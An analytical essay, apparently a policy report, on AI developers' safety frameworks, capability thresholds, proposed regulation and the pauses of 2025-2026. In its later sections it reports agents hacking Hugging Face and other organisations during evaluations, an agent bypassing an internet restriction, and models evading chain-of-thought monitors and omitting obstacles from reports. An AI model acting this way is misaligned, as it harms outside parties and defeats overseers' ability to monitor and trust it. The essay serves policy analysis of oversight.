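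Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Employees can act as a check on such decisions if they have somewhere to take a complaint. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated procedure for reporting breaches of its policy, with protection against retaliation, more channels for reports and a way to make informal inquiries. The procedure should help someone who knows that the company has skipped a required step, but it offers less to someone who thinks the chief executive has misjudged a borderline case, because the policy leaves that judgement to him.

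### Who may rewrite the policy

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first four appeared over twenty months, and the last five appeared within 134 days, 27 to 43 days apart. A developer that can change its policy every month can change it several times while it trains and tests a single model. Frequent revision does not by itself show that standards fell, because some of these revisions increased outside scrutiny, such as the one that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review.

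METR anticipated part of this problem in 2023, when it recommended that a policy include a way to prevent rushed or opaque changes. Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, so outsiders can see them, but the log does not give them time to object before a revision takes effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always warned it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

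A notice period would make it harder for a developer to rewrite its policy so that a finished model passes. For example, looser thresholds could take effect only after six months, while stricter ones applied at once. The developer could still correct a bad test, but it would have to propose the correction before it knew which model would need it, or else delay that model. The drawback is that a threshold that turned out to be plainly wrong would hold up a harmless model for six months.

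### When a rival's conduct excuses a developer

The clauses about competitors began as narrow exceptions. To use the one in METR's scheme, a developer had to have already lobbied intensively for regulation. It then had to admit that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and keep working with the authorities to restrict all developers, itself included. Invoking the clause would have embarrassed a company, so the clause had some value as a restraint. However, the company would have judged for itself whether it had met the conditions.

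Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Under version 2, which set a lower bar, Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

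Under version 2, Anthropic's requirements applied even if it could not tell what its rivals were doing. In version 3, Anthropic promises to keep to the stricter safeguards only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Developers can rarely inspect one another's safeguards, so Anthropic is likely to lack that confidence most of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if competitors already pose the same risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk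 of severe harm. It also commits to staying more protective than the other developer.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. A company that refuses to give help attackers can already get elsewhere loses customers and prevents little harm. But if several developers follow this reasoning, their safeguards can stay weak even after the rival that prompted the cuts has improved. Suppose three companies each block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks half. Attackers move to the fourth model, so the first three each cut their own rate to 55 per cent, which is still more protective than the fourth. If the fourth company later improves to 95 per cent, the other three become the weak point. None of them can reduce the risk much by restoring its safeguards alone, because attackers can use the other two. To prevent this, the clause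 would have to restore the old requirement automatically once the rival improved.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) measures how much developers commit themselves to. The paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. It scores twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores is accompanied by supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

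Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, scored lowest, with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 51 per cent overall. The study calls this score the peer ceiling, and it varied widely between the four areas of the assessment.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
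|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: tolerable risk and thresholds | 17% | 28% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would score only 28 per cent in the area that covers thresholds, the lowest such score of any area. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The assessment's criteria called for each measure of risk to be paired with a measure of the safeguards it would require, and for a reason to think that meeting the safeguard measure would keep the remaining risk tolerable.

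In governance, the typical company's promises fall furthest short of what at least one company has already promised. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a post resembling a dedicated executive risk officer. A regulator could reasonably require these arrangements now, because they don't depend on advances in evaluation science. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Some had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for developing a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

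The percentages compare each framework with a demanding ideal and don't measure how likely a company is to behave safely. That ideal comes largely from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. The scoring required subjective judgement. It recorded whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Its findings about vague wording are easier to rely on than the exact scores because readers can check them against the quoted text.

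### What the law enforces

California's SB 53 makes developers' voluntary promises enforceable but mostly leaves developers in control of them. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law does not set them. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

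The fine further discourages open breach, which was already the way around a threshold that developers had most reason to avoid. The duty to justify changes makes amending a threshold a little harder, but the developer can publish its reasons after the change. The fine may also discourage precision, because the attorney general can more easily check a promise to act when a model scores 50 per cent than a promise to act when a risk becomes "severe", a term the company's lawyers can dispute. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

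The maximum fine for one violation is small compared with the money at stake. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, roughly 81,000 times that fine. A public finding that a company had broken the law could cost it far more than the fine, but that depends on how customers, investors and staff react, just as it does when a company breaks a voluntary promise.

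Which document is legally enforceable also matters. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI also keeps a separate document on legal requirements. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under the law, a company could break a promise in its better-known policy without violating the law.

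An early test involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as having High cyber ability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. Both sides accepted the High classification but disagreed about what it required. If a developer's later explanation of its intentions settles such disputes, the law will punish little beyond breaches that the developer admits. Developers would take a greater risk in relying on a convenient interpretation if courts instead asked how an ordinary reader would have understood the text.

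The EU asks for more. A developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. They still propose the tiers, but the AI Office can challenge a framework it finds inadequate. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about a release.

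Williams and Freund point out that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also draws on developers' frameworks. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This is part of what METR hoped for in 2023, when it described voluntary policies as practice for regulation and expected outsiders to want stricter standards than developers had set themselves. So far, lawmakers have mainly required developers to write frameworks and left them to choose the thresholds.

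### Thresholds set by an agency

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed that the United States go further. His outline for federal legislation has five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a more general control on the pace of frontier development. The legislation would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier.

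Amodei considers two kinds of law. One would cap the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, and the other would forbid them to train or deploy a model above a certain capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second, with a regulatory agency choosing the thresholds, according to UA.News. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that a government body or an authorised third party would do the testing. Under clear procedures, the authorities could block a model's release, or stop a company from training it or using it internally, if the risk to society was unacceptable.

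This would remove most of the ways a developer can get around a threshold. The developer could no longer make the final ruling or amend the limit, and a clause about competitors would lose much of its justification if the law bound all the leading American companies equally. The law would not cover foreign developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China.

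He would also let states impose stricter rules in most areas, and would keep developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the legislation. That liability would give a developer a reason to be careful with a model just below the legal threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability is not enough on its own, because developers' incentives differ from the public's.

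### Waiting before one model helps to build the next

The speed limit on self-improvement is a different kind of threshold because the developer would have to wait regardless of its test results. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days. The responsible agency could extend the period, and narrow exceptions would allow work on safety. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The delay would give people time to study a model before the company used it to improve the next one.

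Anthropic has begun a trial of a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. It also reports that the company may lengthen the period.

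Neither The Straits Times nor Mynavi News reports a calculation behind 14, 60 or 90 days. To see what difference the choice makes, suppose a company needs 120 days to build each model with its predecessor's help, or 30 days once AI does most of the work, and makes no progress while it waits.

| Waiting period | Total time if building takes 120 days | Total time if building takes 30 days | Most generations possible in a year |
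|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 30 days | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 134 days | 44 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 90 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 120 days | 4 |

A 14-day wait adds about an eighth to a slow cycle and nearly half to a fast one, while a 60-day wait triples the fast cycle. A fixed delay therefore slows development only a little while people still do much of the work and becomes more restrictive as AI takes over, which suits its purpose. The last column gives the maximum number of generations a year if building took no time. Researchers might be able to study each model properly at six generations a year, but probably not at 26. Staff and older models could keep working during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests.

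The delay limits how often a model can help build its successor, but not how much more capable each successor may be. It also applies only if someone decides that a model is a significant advance. A company could therefore greatly increase its models' ability without waiting, by training a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

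Anthropic's trial leaves these decisions to Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company draws the line between research on capabilities, which has to wait, and research on safety, which does not. The same work can serve both, since a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning may also make the model more capable. The blog also objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date of Anthropic's delayed training run nor the standard that will end the delay. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, so an outsider may eventually be able to check compliance. But a reviewer who can confirm that a company followed its rule may still be unable to stop the company from changing it.

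The 14 days are less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants the law to require. This is consistent with his company's argument about acting alone, because a long delay puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too. But a successful 14-day trial would be weak evidence of how companies would cope with 60 days.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on intelligence

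A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models are doing.

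Altman and Brockman give no figures. They suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words or word fragments that actually come next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct continuation a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a model would cross the threshold when its perplexity fell below a certain value.

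A perplexity threshold leaves less room for interpretation than a description such as "substantially contribute", but perplexity depends on the text used to measure it. A nursery rhyme is easier for any model to predict than a new mathematical proof, so companies that used different texts could not share a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at difficult tasks without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but the values come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

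The statement also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI had been more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It thought the world would eventually need an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that could audit any project above a certain capability or amount of computing power and restrict how the developer deployed its systems. It also suggested limiting how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Altman called the new proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Without those details, each developer would still measure its own models and decide whether its safeguards were sufficient.

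### Whether a regulator would hold the line better

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the established companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep competitors out. UA.News reports that critics found support for this suspicion in a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried. He argues that companies usually gain such influence slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and many distrust the industry.

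The space shuttle's history strengthens the objection, because NASA was a government agency and its standards still slipped. But NASA was also trying to keep its own shuttle on schedule. A regulator with no model to sell would avoid that conflict, though politicians who feared losing a race with China might pressure it. NASA's reviewers also depended on the project team for information, and an AI agency that relied on developers' summaries would have the same weakness. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside companies would help, provided they reported to the agency and the developer could not dismiss them.

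Expertise is harder for a regulator to supply. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own models, says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations should count. An agency would have to compete with the companies for the few people who understand the tests, or license outside auditors who might depend on the same companies for work. A poorly informed regulator could forbid a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one and give the developer an excuse for releasing it. The risk of mistaken approval is a good reason to keep developers liable even when they comply with the rules.

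An agency would also be slow. Anthropic's tests changed too often even for its own board to approve each one, and a public rule-making process would take longer still. A threshold tied to a particular test could be obsolete before it became law. The delay would help by preventing a company from quickly getting a limit raised when a valuable model is about to cross it, but it would also hold up a stricter limit when a new danger appeared.

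Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the agency control over the capability threshold and the consequences of crossing it, while independent testers updated the evaluations. A threshold such as "can automate a complete attack on a well-defended network" is likely to remain meaningful longer than a score on any existing exercise. Lawmakers could also let the agency tighten a threshold immediately but require it to publish its evidence and wait before loosening one. A developer with new evidence that a threshold was too strict could still get it changed, though probably too late for the model it was about to release.

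## What developers did when models reached a threshold

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to decide what to do about models that had reached a threshold, or might have. If fixing thresholds early prevents standards from eroding, the companies would be expected to keep to them even when that was difficult. But in most cases they had the required safeguards ready by the time they decided, so keeping to the threshold required little extra of them. The hardest case was OpenAI's Astra, because the company's framework required it to halt development.

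### Anthropic activates its third safety level

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, applied its third safety level to a model. Its policy required this level for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule it out.

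Part of the evidence was an uplift trial described in Anthropic's system card, the testing report that developers publish with a new model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards. The first group's plans scored 25 per cent on average and the second group's scored 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of five times would add significant risk and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The result was below both figures, but Anthropic thought it was too close to be reassuring.

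The company treated a score just below its limit as a warning, though it could have cited the figure as a reason to do nothing. The trial measured planning rather than laboratory work, and a larger trial that followed did not settle whether the risk was high.

But Anthropic had little reason to avoid the ruling, because the activation was fairly easy. The main safeguard for users was a set of filters that block conversations about making such weapons. Anthropic had these ready, so it could announce the ruling and release the model on the same day.

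The third safety level also required better protection for the model's weights. About a week before the release, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who already work with the systems that hold the weights. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against these employees, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data that it had worked hard on.

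The amendment settled the disagreement in favour of the standard that Anthropic could meet. Anthropic met one requirement but narrowed another that it might have failed. This may have been sensible, since a company learns more about what is feasible as it gets closer to having to meet a requirement. But the change came just before a valuable model needed it, as one would expect under production pressure, and outsiders had almost no time to object.

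### OpenAI's rulings of High

OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The fixed date guards against drift, because a developer can't excuse a new model by arguing that last year's model was nearly as helpful.

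Reaching the High threshold required safeguards against misuse before release, as well as stronger security. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had described its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. It was therefore able to release ChatGPT agent without announcing a delay.

In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Unlike a High rating in biology, this rating requires safeguards against the model's own misaligned behaviour, in addition to safeguards against malicious users, if OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company.

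The layout of OpenAI's framework helps to explain why the company and its critics later disagreed about this requirement. One column of the table describes the risk and mentions models that combine cyber ability with the ability to act for long periods without direction. The next column lists the safeguards and doesn't include that condition. OpenAI relied on the first column when it released the model without the extra safeguards. A precautionary ruling of High therefore still left the company to decide which safeguards High required.

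### An early alert and a narrow reading

When Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed the early-warning threshold for cyber attacks in 2025, Google DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards and did not withdraw the model. Later that year, Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to its highest-paying subscribers "after delays for safety evaluations", according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. The delays gave testers time to look for problems but are not evidence that they found any.

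In 2026, Anthropic's decisions about whether models had reached its weapons thresholds depended on how it interpreted the thresholds' wording. It kept applying its third safety level to models that might help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers help with novel weapons, and in April the company conceded that many models would already meet that threshold if it were read literally. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold.

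The company interpreted an ambiguous description in the way that suited it, which is the kind of ruling that worried Karnofsky. However, this ruling is weaker evidence of pressure than it would have been a year earlier. By June 2026 Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so ruling that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold would have had much less serious consequences for the company.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

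If a model is Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain that standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, as of the night before, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, continued the rest, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that its framework required this, but the framework strictly required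 it to halt development.

OpenAI published its definitive ruling on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

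OpenAI could have used the ambiguity in its definition to argue that this fell short of Critical. The definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity, whereas OpenAI's published examples involve a few pieces of software. OpenAI still ruled that Astra was Critical, but by then it also considered the safeguards sufficient, so the ruling did not prevent the release. The admission of 7 August was a greater burden on OpenAI because much of the work on safeguards remained.

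On one reading, OpenAI complied with its framework because the duty to halt never took effect. That duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have. For models that OpenAI expects to reach that level, the framework asks for extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI added. When it later ruled that Astra was Critical, it announced in the same statement that the safeguards were adequate.

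This defence conflicts with how OpenAI had previously read "cannot rule out". It could not rule out that ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were High, so it treated them as High. Treating Astra as Critical on 7 August for the same reason would have required OpenAI to stop all development of the model until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI was more willing to apply a threshold as a precaution when it required filters than when it required halting development.

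OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework on 18 August, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the old definitions. *Path to Astra* comes closest to stating a Critical standard, but it sets aims rather than limits: safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with Astra, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. The framework also requires OpenAI to choose a measure of success for each safeguard and a level it must reach. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not state a minimum acceptable rate.

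OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. This safeguard also looked weaker for Astra than for earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Because no limit was set in advance, outsiders cannot tell how much worse the result would have had to be to delay the release.

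OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers received the model first, other paying customers were to follow, and users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The 27 days are a poor measure of the delay because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, but the company confirmed that it had held back parts of both the development and the release.

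The Critical threshold led OpenAI to issue a public warning, interrupt work it considered insecure and restrict who could use the finished model. It did not lead to the complete halt that the text describes.

### Stops that no threshold required

Most of the other interruptions of 2026 followed events that capability thresholds could not have caught. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time.

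OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and the early results for Astra. Two weeks later the company linked the two-week pause to the break-in alone. It kept its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August.

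The break-in also showed that OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on models in internal use and the largest training runs, did not cover every test in which a model had access to tools. The framework did little to prevent this, because its safeguards against misaligned models at High are for large-scale internal deployment, and a test run does not clearly count as deployment.

Afterwards OpenAI adopted rules that resemble thresholds on a smaller scale. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm and should pause the activity if they cannot. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as supporters of thresholds recommend. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per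 cent to the computing cost of the activity.

Anthropic found a similar problem when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It paused some of its training environments. Starting in April, before it disclosed the hacks, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. These criteria were also thresholds set in advance, but they applied to the company's own security rather than to a model's capabilities. Anthropic also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape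 its test environment and alerts a person, Fortune reported.

In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and later that month paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU attributes that decision to company researchers' safety concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's capability thresholds do not set a limit for such behaviour.

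By November OpenAI had a successor ready, GPT-6.2 Astra. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High for its ability to speed up AI research, the first time it had released a model at that level. High in this category means that, compared with 2024, the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework requires only stronger security in response, so this rating too added relatively little work for OpenAI.

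According to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and better at evading the monitors in some tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is mostly about the model's performance and price. OpenAI did not publish a limit on unauthorised behaviour before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders have to trust that something important improved. With a published limit, they could have seen by how much GPT-6.1 Astra failed and whether its successor passed.

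Anthropic's decisions that November depended even more on judgement. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and suspended the general release of new frontier models. It also delayed full use of one such model inside the company, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the training delay, and that the company would extend it if its progress on safety and security was still unsatisfactory in January. By his account, Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety work and had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems.

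In the same month, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. However, version 3.4 of its policy did not require a delay, and the company did not give the threshold as its reason for delaying. Anthropic had also just listed its shares, and Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News. Companies can therefore accept expensive delays when no rule compels them to, though outsiders cannot predict such decisions. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he does not say which findings would convince it of that.

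### One clear case in ten

The table lists all these rulings and stops. A stop means a company held back training, internal use or a release for safety reasons. The table also includes the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in 2026, when the company had no threshold for cyber abilities.

| Date | Company and model | Reason | What the company held back | Did a pre-set threshold cause a stop? |
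|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Model passed the cyber alert | Nothing | No stop |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Company could not rule out the weapons threshold | Nothing announced | No stop |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Precautionary High in biology | Nothing announced | No stop |
| Late 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think | Time for safety evaluations | Release | No |
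| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Precautionary High in cybersecurity | No general halt | No stop |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos | Judgement | Release | No |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Company ruled it below the higher weapons threshold | Nothing because of this ruling | No stop |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, latest models | Hugging Face break-in, and perhaps Astra's results | Reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Partly, at most |
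| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Company could not rule out Critical | Work below the new security standard, and parts of the release | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, future versions of Astra | Break-in and Astra's results | Largest training run, until 28 August | Partly |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, several models | Break-ins during tests | Some training environments | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, most capable models | Agent got round an internet restriction | Training, testing and tool use | No |
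| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | Release | No |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI research | Nothing announced | No stop |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, models in general | Company declared its AI research threshold met | Nothing because of this ruling | No stop |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, next model | Judgement | Training, for at least six weeks | No |
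| November 2026 | Anthropic, new frontier models | Judgement | General release | No |

A pre-set threshold clearly caused one of the ten stops and may have contributed to two more. All three were at OpenAI, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was already tightening its security when Astra's results arrived, and might have held back some of the same work without a threshold. Companies ruled seven times that a model had reached, or might have reached, a threshold or an alert, and one of those rulings led to a stop.

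The result is close to Karnofsky's February 2026 prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He never regarded a large voluntary pause as a main purpose of these policies. He wanted them chiefly to make companies build safeguards urgently, to give regulators practices to copy, and to spread understanding of the risks. If he is right about the purpose, counting how often companies stopped is mostly the wrong way to judge the policies.

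### Safeguards that came before the ruling

A threshold can work without ever causing a stop, because it can lead a company to prepare safeguards early. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build. A company that starts building it when its model crosses the threshold has to wait six months. A company that started five months earlier waits one month, and a company that started six months earlier does not wait at all. Counting stops would therefore miss the company where the threshold did the most good.

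Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy made its models more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been. Researchers prioritized developing the filters that block jailbreaks largely because the policy required them. Engineers then had to build the filters into live products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that companies selling Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people had more pressing work and their own views about what was dangerous, but the published goal gave them a common reason to cooperate.

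The public report on these safeguards also affected later discussions about changing them. Karnofsky writes that when staff considered loosening a filter, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Having to explain a change is a milder form of the penalty for breaking a promise.

His account is plausible and specific, but he helped design the scheme, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. He is unsure whether resistance to this kind of jailbreak deserved so much effort. The policy also did not ensure that the filters were always on, since Anthropic later disclosed that they had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months.

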